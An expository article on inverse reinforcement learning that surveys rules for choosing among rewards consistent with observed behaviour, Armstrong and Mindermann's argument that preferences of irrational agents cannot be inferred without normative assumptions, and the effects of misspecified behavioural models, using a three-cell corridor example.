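Sometimes no reward fits both policies, which exposes a false assumption. When the rank is 2n − 1, the nk equations leave nk − (2n − 1) independent checks. The corridor has only one, which the example above passes, while a maze with 49 cells and five actions has 148. But a failed check doesn't show whether the observer was wrong about the person's wants, knowledge or noise.

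An error in the noise level matters less if it is the same everywhere, since it then only rescales the inferred reward. Villin and colleagues show that, for small errors, the resulting loss grows at most with the square of the relative error in the noise level. They count the entropy bonus as part of the person's value, so the wrong scale causes a loss even if the ranking of policies by reward alone is correct, and more demonstrations do not remove this loss.

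The hardest assumption to satisfy in practice may be that the person knows the layout of each environment. If someone who wants C does not notice the new door in A, they have no reason to leave B, and an observer who sees them stay would conclude that they are avoiding A. Giving people time to learn each layout reduces this risk, but then each additional environment takes more time.

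## Rules for choosing one reward among many that fit

Watching a person in more environments takes time and is often impossible to arrange, but an analyst with a single record may still need one reward function. The reward is identified only if the data and the behavioural model rule out every other candidate. Using a rule to pick one of several remaining candidates is called selection.

An IRL algorithm returns a reward whether the data determine it or the algorithm selects it from many that fit, so the output alone does not show which happened. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that most popular algorithms return an arbitrary member of the feasible set. In some maximum entropy methods, the choice depends on the numerical optimiser. One check is to rerun the algorithm with a different selection rule. If the new reward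 fits equally well but describes a different preference, the algorithm selected the first reward from several that fit. According to *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, there is generally no consensus on how to select a reward.

### The largest margin

Ng and Russell wanted a reward that makes the observed actions as much better than the alternatives as possible. Their rule also penalises large rewards, because they regarded small ones as simpler. In the notation used earlier for the inequalities, it is to maximise

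Σₛ minₐ [ (P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ]ₛ − λ Σₛ |R(s)|

over the feasible set, where the minimum covers the actions the person did not take. Slides from Brown University (2024) explain the two additions to the plain margin. Without a limit R_max on each reward, the margin could grow forever, and the penalty λ favours sparse rewards, which are zero in most states.

For someone who always goes right in the corridor, the three margins add up to 3.8R_C − 2R_A − 1.8R_B. If each reward must lie between −1 and 1, the selected reward depends on λ as follows.

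| Penalty λ | Selected (R_A, R_B, R_C) | Preference between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.8 | (−1, −1, 1) | None |
| 1.8 to 2 | (−1, 0, 1) | B |
| 2 to 3.8 | (0, 0, 1) | None |
| Above 3.8 | (0, 0, 0) | None |

Whether this person seems to prefer B to A depends on λ, which the record cannot determine. With a wall between B and C, a machine using λ = 1.9 would take the person from A to B and keep them there. For the person who dislikes B, this is the same harmful mistake as copying "always right".

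The first and third rows describe the same preference in different units, so the penalty also differs between rewards that no behaviour could distinguish. It also depends on where zero is set, although adding a constant to every reward doesn't change what the person does.

Choosing a reward by its margin assumes that the person would lose a lot by acting differently. That may be true of a surgeon, but someone may also walk right every day for a tiny gain. The rule works better for imitation. If λ is below 3.8, going right is strictly best in every cell under the selected reward, so a machine maximising that reward reproduces the behaviour. Rewards with ties do not guarantee this.

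### A prior over rewards

Bayesian IRL, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, starts with a probability for each reward, called the prior. It then multiplies this by the probability of the observed actions under that reward:

P(R | actions) ∝ P(actions | R) × P(R)

When two rewards predict the same behaviour, no record can change the odds between them, so the prior decides.

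Suppose the analyst gives equal weight to all state-only rewards between −1 and 1, then sees the person always go right. The feasible rewards include every case with R_A < R_B < R_C. They also include 90% of the cases with R_B < R_A < R_C, since R_A must lie in the lowest nine-tenths of the gap between the other two. The probability that the person prefers B to A is therefore 1/1.9, or about 53%. This figure comes from the prior and the shape of the feasible set, so it isn't a finding about the person, and watching for longer won't change it.

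Giving equal weight to rewards also does not give equal weight to behaviours. Before the person acts, this prior gives a probability of about 32% to "always right" being optimal, and under 2% to "stay in A, and otherwise go right". It gives zero probability to pacing between A and B but staying in C, because that is optimal only if all three rewards are equal. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, also by Lazzati and Metelli, proves that the uniform prior can favour some behaviours over others under all three standard behavioural models. In one of its examples, with two states and two actions, the weight on one of the four policies approaches a sixth, instead of a quarter, as the discount factor approaches 1.

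Lazzati and Metelli replace this prior with one that gives every relevant policy equal weight. The new prior depends on the environment, so it may be biased again in a different one. A person's preferences, however, presumably don't change when a wall is added to the environment. Lazzati and Metelli use their prior only as a mathematical tool for choosing a reward, and don't claim that people's rewards follow it.

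The prior also affects which reward function is chosen when behaviour is noisy. Suppose the person goes right 80% of the time in every cell, λ = 1 (here λ is again the weight on the entropy bonus), and the prior gives each of the six rewards an independent normal distribution with mean zero and equal variance. Once the analyst knows the policy exactly, the average of the reward functions that still fit, weighted by their probability, is the one among them with the smallest sum of squares.

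| Cell | Reward for going right | Reward for going left |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | −0.76 |
| B | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| C | 0.76 | −0.01 |

This reward describes a person who enjoys pushing against the wall at C, dislikes pushing against the wall at A and cares little about the other steps. It fits the observed actions perfectly, as does the reward from v = 0, which describes someone who likes walking right everywhere.

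More demonstrations from the same environment cannot settle which of the rewards that fit them is right. Villin and colleagues therefore remove from each environment's data the directions in which these rewards differ before estimating the reward, so that sampling noise doesn't push the estimate along them. A Bayesian can instead report the width of the posterior, which shows uncertainty that the average alone would hide, though the width depends partly on the prior.

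### State-only rewards

An analyst can also assume that the person cares only about where they are. No state-only reward exactly fits the 80% walker. If the record covers all three cells equally often, the most probable state-only reward is about (0, 0.30, 1.19), up to a constant. Under this reward, the walker appears to want to be in C, though they may simply enjoy moving to the right.

Here the data can provide evidence against the assumption. This reward predicts that the person goes right 87% of the time in B and 73% of the time in A and C. With a few hundred visits to each cell, an analyst would notice that the true figure is 80% everywhere. The largest-margin rule can't be checked this way, because it only chooses among rewards that already fit the data.

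Passing the test doesn't prove the assumption that the reward doesn't depend on actions, because potential shaping still produces action-dependent rewards that fit equally well. But the assumption might be true of the person, and an analyst may have independent reasons to believe it. For example, a commuter may well care about reaching the office and not about the direction of each turn.

### Fixing the reward of a reference action

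Economists often assume that one option, such as doing nothing, has a known reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalises this to a condition on the average reward in each state,

Σₐ μ(a | s) R(s, a) = g(s)

where the analyst chooses the weights μ and the value g. Putting all the weight on one action fixes that action's reward. The weights can also differ between states. Like the anchor policy that Hao and colleagues used, such a condition leaves exactly one reward that fits a maximum causal entropy policy. With the weight on the entropy bonus set to 1, the analyst finds it by estimating the policy and solving a linear equation for Q:

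Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) − g(s) + γ E[ Σₐ′ μ(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′) ]

The reward is Q(s, a) minus the μ-weighted average of Q over actions in state s, plus g(s). Standard methods can handle both steps, which is much of the approach's appeal.

The analyst could assume that the 80% walker gets nothing from standing still, so pushing against either wall has a reward of zero. In B, no action leaves the person where they are, so the analyst has to pick another reference.

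| Step | Reward if "left" is the reference in B | Reward if "right" is the reference in B |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1.4 | 13.9 |
| B to A | 0 | −13.9 |
| B to C | 13.9 | 0 |
| C to B | −13.9 | −1.4 |

In the first column, the person wants to step from B into C, and in the second, from A into B, but their behaviour is the same in both. According to the paper, the choice matters to anyone who wants to interpret the reward or use it in a new environment.

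The condition can also come from measurement. In a medical setting, historical records may show the average outcome of standard care for patients in each state. If these outcomes capture what the physician or patient wants, the analyst can set g to the average and μ to the policy behind the records. The analyst then identifies the reward instead of selecting one, because the missing numbers come from data about rewards.

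### Few changes and few motives

If rewards can change over time, even more candidates fit the observed actions. *Efficient Reward Identification* proposes two ways to choose among them, both for the maximum causal entropy model.

One rule is to choose the reward function that changes as few times as possible. The algorithm works backwards from the deadline, finds the longest final stretch that a constant reward can explain, and then repeats this on the steps before it. This greedy method finds an exact solution in polynomial time, although minimising the number of changes is usually computationally hard.

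If the person in the corridor goes right 80% of the time in every cell at every step until the deadline, a reward that doesn't change over time can explain this behavior. If at least two steps remain, that reward is unique up to a constant, and it describes someone who likes walking right. A person who wants to be in C on the last step but dislikes entering it earlier could behave the same way, but the rule excludes this person because what they want changes over time.

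When several solutions have the same number of changes, the algorithm provably puts each change, counting back from the deadline, as early as possible. The date an analyst infers for someone's change of mind may therefore be a product of the algorithm.

The second proposal assumes that the same few unknown features explain the reward at all times, and only their weights change. Finding the smallest number of features means minimising the rank of a matrix, which the paper approximates with an easier convex problem. Even if the number is right, the features do not have unique meanings. For example, any reward that combines "being in C" and "avoiding A" also combines "being in C" and "being in C while avoiding A", with different weights. The analyst would therefore learn that two motives are enough to explain the reward, but not which two the person has.

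Both assumptions are plausible for many people over short periods. They are less plausible for someone whose tastes drift a little every day. The first rule would represent that person's tastes as changing in as few jumps as possible.

### Choosing for the worst case

Instead of picking a reward and hoping that it is right, a machine can choose an action that will do tolerably well whichever candidate is true. Lazzati and Metelli define a loss L(R, x), the harm done by choosing x if the true reward is R. Their rule is to choose the x that minimises

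max L(R, x) over all R in the feasible set

If the true reward belongs to the set, the loss cannot exceed this minimum, which they call the uninformativeness of the data for the task.

Suppose the person in the walled corridor starts in A and has a state-only reward between −1 and 1 in each cell. Before the wall went up, they always moved right. The loss is the discounted reward they miss in the new environment.

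| Machine's policy | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|
| Stay in A | 18.0 |
| Go to B and stay there | 16.2 |
| Leave A with a 10% chance at each step, then stay in B | 8.5 |

The third policy is best by this rule. It divides the person's discounted future almost evenly between A and B. It gives up part of the possible gain to limit the loss, so it is not the best policy for anyone who prefers one of these cells to the other.

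Without limits on the rewards, the difference between A and B could matter to someone by any amount, and every policy would have an infinite worst-case loss. If the analyst allowed R_B to be as low as −5, the best policy would spend only about half as much discounted time in B. The choice of limits therefore acts partly as a prior, and people with extreme preferences have the most influence on the result because the policy is chosen for the worst case. Minimising the worst-case loss is also computationally hard for planning problems in general.

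Lazzati and Metelli offer an efficient algorithm, Rob-ReL, for the simpler task of estimating how much better one policy is than another. It finds the smallest and largest differences that any feasible reward allows and returns the midpoint. In their example, a simulated person called Alice has preferences about objects on a road, and the true advantage of always steering right over always steering left was 0.39. Six pieces of feedback, including one demonstration and several comparisons, left a range from −0.62 to 1.02. Since that range includes zero, the feedback did not establish which policy Alice preferred. The algorithm returned 0.20, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.82, whereas picking an arbitrary feasible reward could have led to an error of 1.64.

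The reward that leads to the best compromise can lie outside the feasible set. Suppose a guest values either dish 1 at 1 and dish 2 at 0, or the reverse, and values dish 3 at 0.5 in both cases. Serving dish 3 limits the loss to 0.5, but neither candidate reward, nor any mixture of the two, makes dish 3 the only best choice. A machine that must pass a single reward to a planner would therefore do best with one that leads to dish 3, even though that reward is certainly false as a description of the guest.

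### Choosing for the average case

A less cautious rule could minimise the average loss over the feasible set. For each candidate reward, the loss is the value of the best policy minus the value of the chosen policy. Only the second term depends on the choice, and a policy's value is linear in the reward, so minimising the average loss is the same as planning with the average reward. *Generalizing Behavior* proves this result and calls the average reward the centroid.

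With the paper's policy-neutral priors, the centroids have short formulas, up to a positive scale factor and a constant:

| Behavioural model | Centroid for state s and action a |
|---|---|
| Optimal, with one action per state | 1 if the person takes a in s, otherwise 0 |
| Maximum causal entropy | log π(a \| s) |
| Boltzmann-rational | log π(a \| s) − maxₐ′ log π(a′ \| s) |

The formula for optimal behaviour applies to the states the person visits, and the other two assume that they visit every state.

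Every feasible reward contains a free value for each state. The priors treat positive and negative values alike, so these free values average to zero in the centroid, leaving only the part of the reward that favours the observed actions. In the corridor, all three centroids therefore reward walking right itself, regardless of what the person hopes to reach by doing so.

If the behavioural model is correct, planning with the centroid is guaranteed to be optimal under the true reward in the person's own environment. This is not guaranteed in other environments. In the layout with the detour, going right from C leads through the door to A, and then to B. A machine using the centroid would take someone out of C and leave them in B. If they wanted C, with rewards (0, 0, 1), this would be worth 1 to them, compared with 10 for staying.

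Averaging over state-only rewards leads to the opposite choice. With equal weight on all feasible rewards between −1 and 1, the average is about (−0.29, −0.24, 0.50), so the machine stays in C. Both machines minimise an average loss over rewards that fit the same record, but they act differently because only one analyst allowed preferences about actions. The centroid paper acknowledges earlier findings that log π could fail as a reward in new environments. Its own result concerns the average loss under its chosen prior, and that loss may still be large.

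### Prediction and fidelity

Any reward that reproduces the person's policy is good enough for predicting what they will do in a familiar environment, so the easiest one to compute is a sensible choice. This makes the margin rule and the centroids attractive. The worst-case rule has an advantage for acting in a new environment because it bounds how much could go wrong, though only within the limits the analyst has set.

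An analyst who wants to know what a person values needs a reason to think the chosen rule is true of that person. A measured outcome for a reference action can provide that reason, as can outside evidence that the person cares only about where they end up, but the analyst's preference for small reward values can't. Analysts can still use a convenient rule if they check how much their conclusions depend on it. Rob-ReL can calculate the worst-case error of any proposed estimate of the person's preference between two policies, including an estimate from another rule. The range of feasible estimates shows whether it is settled which policy the person prefers.

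## When the person's rationality is also unknown

The earlier rules for choosing a reward all took the behavioural model as given. But people forget things, misjudge risks and put off unpleasant tasks, and these failings are too systematic to treat as random noise. An observer who doesn't know a person's biases has to infer both the biases and the reward from the same actions.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that an observer who doesn't know how rational a person is cannot infer that person's preferences from their actions without further assumptions, even if the observer prefers simple explanations. The revised version published at NeurIPS (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) states one step of the argument more cautiously.

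### Planners and rewards

A planner p is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. It stands for everything that connects what a person wants with what they do, including their skill, habits, false beliefs and biases. Perfect optimisation is one planner, given a rule for breaking ties, and Boltzmann-rational choice with β = 1 is another. A person is a pair (p, R), and their behaviour is

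π = p(R)

The argument has three premises:

1. A person's behaviour comes from a planner applied to a reward.
2. The observer sees only the behaviour, though they may see all of it and know the environment perfectly.
3. Any function from rewards to policies could be the planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair of a planner p and a reward function R compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. Every pair compatible with the person's policy predicts their actions perfectly, so observing more actions can't show which pair is correct.

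Theorem 4.1 of the preprint (Theorem 1 in the published version) states that for every policy π and every reward R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward. The feasible set therefore contains every reward function. A person who always goes right in the corridor can't prefer B to C under the optimal model, but they could if we assume no behavioural model.

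### More people who always go right

All six people in this table move right in every cell. The last column gives the best policy for a machine meant to serve them.

| How the person plans | What they want | What the machine should do |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 for each step spent in C | Go to C and stay there |
| Fully anti-rational | −1 for each step spent in C | Stay out of C |
| Rational, but confuses left and right | 1 for each step spent in A | Go to A and stay there |
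| Goes right whatever the reward | Nothing | Anything |
| Greedy | 1 for each step right | Always go right |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for each step right | Always go left |

The anti-rational person chooses the policy with the lowest value. A greedy person takes the action with the highest immediate reward and ignores the future, while an anti-greedy person takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. The anti-greedy person is the least contrived of the three, since anyone steering by a mirror image might similarly turn the wrong way.

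A planner p maps a reward function R to a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann define its negative, −p, by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Applying −p to −R gives p(R), because the two minus signs cancel. So whenever (p, R) is compatible with a policy, (−p, −R) is too, even if the planner has complicated biases.

Noisy choices don't remove the ambiguity either. An observer who assumes the wrong β still recovers the right ranking of policies, but only if the true β is positive. In a one-step decision, a person with reward −R and β = −1 chooses each action with the same probability as one with reward R and β = 1, though their rewards rank policies in opposite order.

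### What any policy can guarantee

Suppose a machine has to act for a person and knows only that each reward lies between −1 and 1. A policy's regret is how much less value it achieves than the best policy, measured by the true reward. According to Theorem 4.2 of the preprint, every policy the machine could follow has, under some reward, at least half the largest regret possible for any policy under any reward.

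To prove this, fix a starting state and let J(π) be the value of a policy π under some reward R. Under −R, every value changes sign, so the worst policy becomes the best. The regret of π is therefore

max J − J(π) under R

J(π) − min J under −R

These add up to max J − min J, so at least one of them is no smaller than half that gap. For the R with the largest gap, the gap equals the largest possible regret, which proves the theorem.

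In the corridor, a machine that starts in C and stays there earns 10 for the person who wants C, while leaving at once and never returning earns 1. Staying therefore loses 9 if the person wants to avoid C, and leaving loses 9 if they want to be there. For any policy, the losses in these two cases add up to 9, so the machine can't guarantee a loss below 4.5.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues had already proved this bound in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), for a machine that observes a reward signal instead of behaviour. In one of their examples, standing in the shower short-circuits a household robot's sensor, which then gives the highest possible reading. Unless the robot knows something about how readings go wrong, it can't tell whether the false reading is the one for the shower or the one for baking cakes. Reversing both the true reward and the corruption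 leaves the readings unchanged, just as reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged. The published version of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper credits the bound to Everitt and colleagues.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also gives a version of the bound for the share of attainable value lost, which holds if the candidate set is rich enough. In that case, the bound doesn't merely reflect a few rewards with very high stakes. Suppose there are two states and the person wants to be in one of them, but the machine cannot determine which. With no discounting, it can do no better than alternate between the two, losing half of the attainable value in either case.

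The bound concerns the worst case, and an observer might consider the worst case improbable. But a probability for each reward requires a probability for each planner:

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p)

If every planner is as probable as its negative, R and −R always make the observed behaviour equally probable. If rational planners are more probable, going right becomes evidence that the person wants C. The conclusion therefore depends on the prior over planners, P(p), which doesn't come from the behaviour.

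### Why simplicity favours the wrong explanations

Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, seems to offer a neutral way to choose P(p). Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of something. They then construct "degenerate" pairs, in which either the planner or the reward contains all the information about the person's behavior.

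Let H be the shortest program that returns the person's action in each state. Any compatible pair determines those actions, so its program can't be much shorter than H. The programs for these three pairs are only slightly longer than H.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Ignore the reward and return H(s) | 0 |
| Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 if the action is H(s), otherwise 0 |
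| Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 if the action is H(s), otherwise 0 |

Theorem 5.1 of the preprint makes this exact. Write ℓ(x) for the length of the shortest program for x in a given programming language. The theorem assumes a constant C that is at least as large as each of the following:

- the extra length needed to combine a planner and a reward into a pair
- the length of the greedy planner, and of the zero reward
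- the extra length needed to turn the policy into the planner that ignores rewards, or into the reward that favours its actions
- the extra length needed to reverse a pair

The third degenerate pair uses four of these steps, because its program must contain the greedy planner, turn the policy into a reward, combine the two and reverse the result. That program's length is therefore at most ℓ(π) + 4C. The programs for the other two pairs have length at most ℓ(π) + 3C. Few programs are that short, so in any set of more than 2^(ℓ(π) + 4C + K) compatible pairs, all three are among the simplest 1/2^K of the set.

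In an ordinary language, each step takes a few lines of code, so these assumptions are mild. They don't hold with a small C in every language, because someone could design one in which the program "0" stands for whichever pair they favour. The published version therefore restricts its results to "reasonable" languages, in which such steps add at most a small constant c. In these languages, the degenerate pairs are at most c longer than the shortest compatible pair, and any pair and its negative differ in length by at most c.

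A difference of a few symbols can still matter, since the usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit. But the shorter explanation need not be the rational one. Suppose the person in the corridor is fleeing A. They could be maximising a reward of −1 in A or minimising a reward of 1 in A. "Minimise" takes about as much code as "maximise", and the second explanation saves a minus sign. The prior would then favour the explanation that the person likes A and is anti-rational.

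Other measures of complexity don't obviously do better. Armstrong and Mindermann consider adding running time to program length, but the planner that ignores rewards runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring a simple reward still allows the first degenerate pair, and requiring a simple planner allows the other two. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex rules out all three, but an observer would then have to consider mixtures, such as a pair whose planner ignores rewards in half of the states and is greedy in the rest.

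### Is the sensible explanation longer?

So far, the argument shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum length. They would mislead an observer who uses Occam's razor only if the sensible pair, the one that matches human judgements of what the person wants and where they go wrong, is longer. Theorem 5.2 of the preprint gives conditions for this. It measures how much immediate reward the person gives up in each state:

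B(s) = R(s, π(s)) − maxₐ R(s, a)

B is 0 everywhere for the first two degenerate pairs and −1 everywhere for the third. For a real person, it should vary from one situation to the next, because people make mistakes and also give up immediate rewards for later ones. The theorem makes two further assumptions about the sensible pair. Computing π and B from the pair takes at most C extra, and describing B takes more than 5C on top of describing π. The length of the sensible pair is then at least

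ℓ(π, B) − C > ℓ(π) + 4C

which makes it longer than all three degenerate pairs.

The claim depends almost entirely on the 5C assumption. One of the reviewers whose comments NeurIPS published with the paper (2018) called the assumption strong and unjustified, and objected that C might be large. The reviewer later found the reply convincing and raised the paper's score. The published version still presents the claim as a conjecture, with three informal arguments for it.

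First, human biases are detailed. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods. This is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects a judgement. A sensible pair has to specify how strong the effect is for each person and product, including why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, people's judgements about rationality vary. Mindermann and Armstrong cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people changed their minds about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles. Any sensible pair would have to include an answer to such questions. Third, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour and have not found one.

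None of these arguments is decisive, because a pair can be complicated and still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour. For example, a person might always take a shortest route to C on a map with a million cells. A list of their actions would have a million entries, but "find a shortest route to C" takes a few lines and already consists of a planner and a reward. H would then contain the sensible pair, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer because they add code to it. The 5C assumption fails here, since B is 0 everywhere when the reward depends only on the cell. Nobody knows whether the shortest program for a human's behaviour would also contain recognisable wants. Even if it did, the reversed pair would be only a few symbols longer.

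Occam's razor fails here, even though scientists use it all the time. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares general relativity with a theory in which angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could distinguish the two, but a physicist can use either one to make predictions, so the choice between them has no practical consequences, whereas the choice between a reward and its negative matters once a machine acts on it. Another NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that people usually use IRL for imitation, and any compatible pair is good enough for that.

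### Which functions should count as planners?

The third premise is the easiest to attack. The planner in the proof of Theorem 4.1 returns the same policy whatever the person wants, so the "reward" attached to it has no effect. It is doubtful that a person with that planner wants anything. Daniel Filan raised a similar objection after a talk that Armstrong gave in 2020. He argued that not everything in someone's head that affects their decisions is a preference, because preferring something normally makes a person more inclined to choose it. Armstrong agreed that the theory needs a richer notion of preference, but replied that the loose structural assumptions in the talk had not narrowed the possibilities nearly enough.

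The observer can rule out the worst rivals with a modest assumption, that from every starting cell the person does better by their own reward than they would by tossing a coin at each step. This excludes a person who wants nothing, is anti-rational, or confuses left and right. It also blocks the proof of Theorem 4.2, which needs both a reward R and its negative, −R. If always going right does better than coin-tossing under R, it does worse under −R, so the two can't both remain in the set.

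Many rewards remain. One is (0, 1, 0.6), which describes a person who likes B best but always overshoots it. From C, staying is worth 6.0 to this person and tossing a coin is worth 5.7, so they meet the requirement. The optimal model excludes this reward because stepping back and forth between C and B would be worth 7.9.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a more specific restriction, in which the person is still learning to act well. In one version, the person is a "no-regret" learner, whose average loss compared with the best fixed way of acting shrinks to zero over time. In another, their behaviour converges to an optimal Boltzmann policy. The paper proves guarantees for several ways of inferring the reward and shows that in other cases no such guarantee is possible. With this approach, the observer doesn't have to treat early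 mistakes as evidence of what the person wants, but does have to assume that the person is improving.

Another idea is to treat biases as sensible shortcuts for a mind with limited time and memory, which would provide a prior over planners. Mindermann and Armstrong think this would be extremely hard to do in practice. They also object that the idea assumes human goals are roughly those of evolution, an assumption they consider certainly false.

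The first premise is also open to question. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that much work on AI assumes a reward or utility function can represent human preferences, and that this assumption has many critics. Mathematically, the premise excludes no behaviour, since any behaviour fits some planner and reward. But if people don't have a single reward function, ruling out the wrong planners won't reveal one.

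### More tasks, or a look inside the brain

The second premise limits the observer to behaviour. Seeing that behaviour in several environments helps much less than when the planner is known. In the corridor with the detour, where a door leads from A to C, the person who wants C goes left from every cell. If the reward must be the same in both layouts, this rules out the greedy person who likes stepping right. But the anti-rational person who hates C also goes left everywhere. Amin and Singh's procedure, which finds the reward of a perfect optimiser from a few dozen environments, would return the opposite of this person's reward. The behaviour also fits a person who ignores rewards and follows a separate habit in each layout.

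Knowing how the brain works would be much more informative, but it might not be enough. In the blog post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Stuart Armstrong describes an agent whose entire program is known. It presses button 0 until someone else presses a third button, X, and then presses button 1. If X stands for coercive brain surgery, the agent wants button 0 and X overrides it. If X frees the agent from tiresome social obligations, it wanted button 1 all along. Or X may simply change which button gives the agent pleasure. The program is the same in all three stories. (Armstrong and Mindermann build on this idea to define when a machine overrides a person's preferences.)

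An appendix to their paper gives a more hopeful example. Alice is playing poker, and only one possible pair of cards would let her opponent, Bob, beat her. Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the winning pair. In this hand, the two rewards are exact opposites, and both explanations treat her as rational given her beliefs. Someone who could read her thoughts would see whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner.

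This works only if the observer can tell which parts of the brain do what. *Learning human preferences*, another of Armstrong's posts, distinguishes three levels of knowledge: what an agent does, the algorithm that produces its actions, and what the parts of that algorithm mean. Several algorithms can produce the same behaviour, and several sets of labels can fit the same algorithm. An observer who knows only that "beliefs" and "preferences" both feed into an "action selector" could swap the first two labels. They could also apply those two labels to tiny components that only relay signals and call everything else the action selector, which is much like the planner that ignores rewards. Requiring preferences to change more slowly than beliefs would rule out some of these labellings.

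The brain may contain more than one thing that could be called reward. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin notes that people value things in many ways and asks which of these a machine should learn. Finding a reward signal in the brain would not answer that question.

An observer who knows the reward from another source can sometimes avoid this problem. Rawat and Rust explain that economists can't recover a person's discount factor, reward and beliefs all at once from their choices. But a tennis server presumably wants to win the game. If analysts set the reward to 1 for winning and 0 for losing, and place some restrictions on the form of the server's beliefs, they can infer what the server believes about the effects of each serve.

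### Normative assumptions

Rohin Shah introduced a repost of Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* by asking whether a machine could learn biases and rewards together. He summarized Armstrong's answer as "Not without more assumptions." Shah went on to study how to learn biases from data, as he explained on the podcast AXRP (2020).

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing assumptions normative. Such an assumption favours one compatible pair over another even though both predict the same behaviour, so observing that behaviour cannot establish the assumption. One example is the assumption that a person chooses better than a coin flip would. Formally, a normative assumption can be a change to the prior over pairs.

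Their example is a spelling bee contestant asked to spell "normative". The contestant says N, O, A, then swears, calls themselves an idiot, blushes and looks at the floor. To a human audience, the contestant obviously wanted to spell the word correctly. But the swearing and blushing are also behaviour, and they fit perfectly with a planner that makes someone misspell words on purpose and then react this way. These reactions are evidence of a mistake only if the observer assumes that shame and regret reveal something about what a person wants.

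The same applies to anything people say about their own errors. In *Learning human preferences* (a separate post with the same main title), Armstrong (2020) compares such statements to a dishonest politician's speech, which is informative only to someone who knows not to take it literally.

Rewarding a machine for reducing shame is also not enough, since it might do so by keeping people away from spelling bees. Armstrong and Mindermann want a small number of assumptions that a machine can extend to new situations. Simplicity is useful again here, because if one blush shows that someone has failed at what they were trying to do, the simplest theory is that most blushes show the same thing.

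Mindermann and Armstrong compare the problem to David Hume's claim that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is. Behaviour is the "is", the reward is the "ought", and a normative assumption connects them. Both inferences do need an extra premise, but what the contestant wants is arguably a fact about the contestant, even if it can't be inferred from behaviour alone. Hume's distinction applies more directly to a later step, from what a person wants to what a machine ought to do for them.

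One objection is that normative assumptions presuppose the answer. Deciding that blushing reveals a mistake, for example, already assumes something about what people want. The objection seems justified in an example from Armstrong's talk. A programmer writes a clickbait filter, sees that it has removed an article that "obviously" isn't clickbait, and fixes the bug. The fix puts the programmer's own values into the filter, which works for other users only because their values are similar.

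However, an assumption can be much less specific than the conclusions it supports. The assumption that a person chooses better than a coin flip doesn't refer to C, yet it rules out the possibility that the person hates being there. It could also be wrong, because someone who confuses left and right would choose worse than a coin flip. An observer who made this assumption would then infer the wrong preferences.

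People routinely judge what others want and what mistakes they make, and their judgements often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong infer from this that people must share normative assumptions they didn't learn from observation. That agreement is a reason to build the same assumptions into a machine, but it doesn't show that the assumptions are correct, since people could all share the same error.

It is still unclear how many assumptions a machine would need. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples of preferences, beliefs and biases are enough for the machine to understand what these words mean. It could then learn the rest from psychology papers and novels, which until then it could treat only as more human behaviour to predict. In the pessimistic scenario, the categories overlap too much for a few examples to separate them. Armstrong argues that anchoring is formally very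 close to a preference of taste, and that moral feelings about purity reuse part of the emotion of disgust. Each correction would then help only with cases like those already labelled. A more intelligent machine would have the same problem, because it would already need a human understanding of minds to learn one from human writing.

In a comment on the post, Sammy Martin suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. For example, people tend to discount the future more in their actions than in what they say they want. If the same preference is behind both, the difference must come from bias. Martin expected this comparison to reduce the number of assumptions needed, though not to zero. The observer would still have to decide how much to trust each source, since someone may approve of saving money only because it sounds responsible.

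## When the assumed model of human behaviour is wrong

The behavioural model an observer assumes may be misspecified, meaning that it does not match how the person really acts. A misspecified model can rule out the true reward and leave a single false one. When behaviour is only ambiguous, by contrast, the true reward is still among the candidates, and the observer can see that there are several.

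Suppose someone in the corridor has rewards (0, −5, 1), so they want C and dislike B. They are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 but short-sighted, with a discount factor of 0.5. The observer assumes the discount factor is 0.9 and is right about everything else, including that the reward depends only on the cell.

| Cell | How often the person goes right | True reward | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
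| A | 12% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 73% | −5 | −3.2 |
| C | 95% | 1 | 0.1 |

Only the reward in the last column fits, up to a constant. The person usually stays in A because the time in C would come too late to matter much to them. The observer believes the person is patient, and so concludes that C offers almost nothing.

Suppose a machine can offer this person a lift from A. The lift takes them permanently to C with a probability of 90%, and otherwise permanently to B. Under the true rewards, each later step is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 on average, compared with 0 in A, so the lift is worth taking at any discount factor. Under the inferred rewards, the average is about −0.2, so the machine leaves the person in A.

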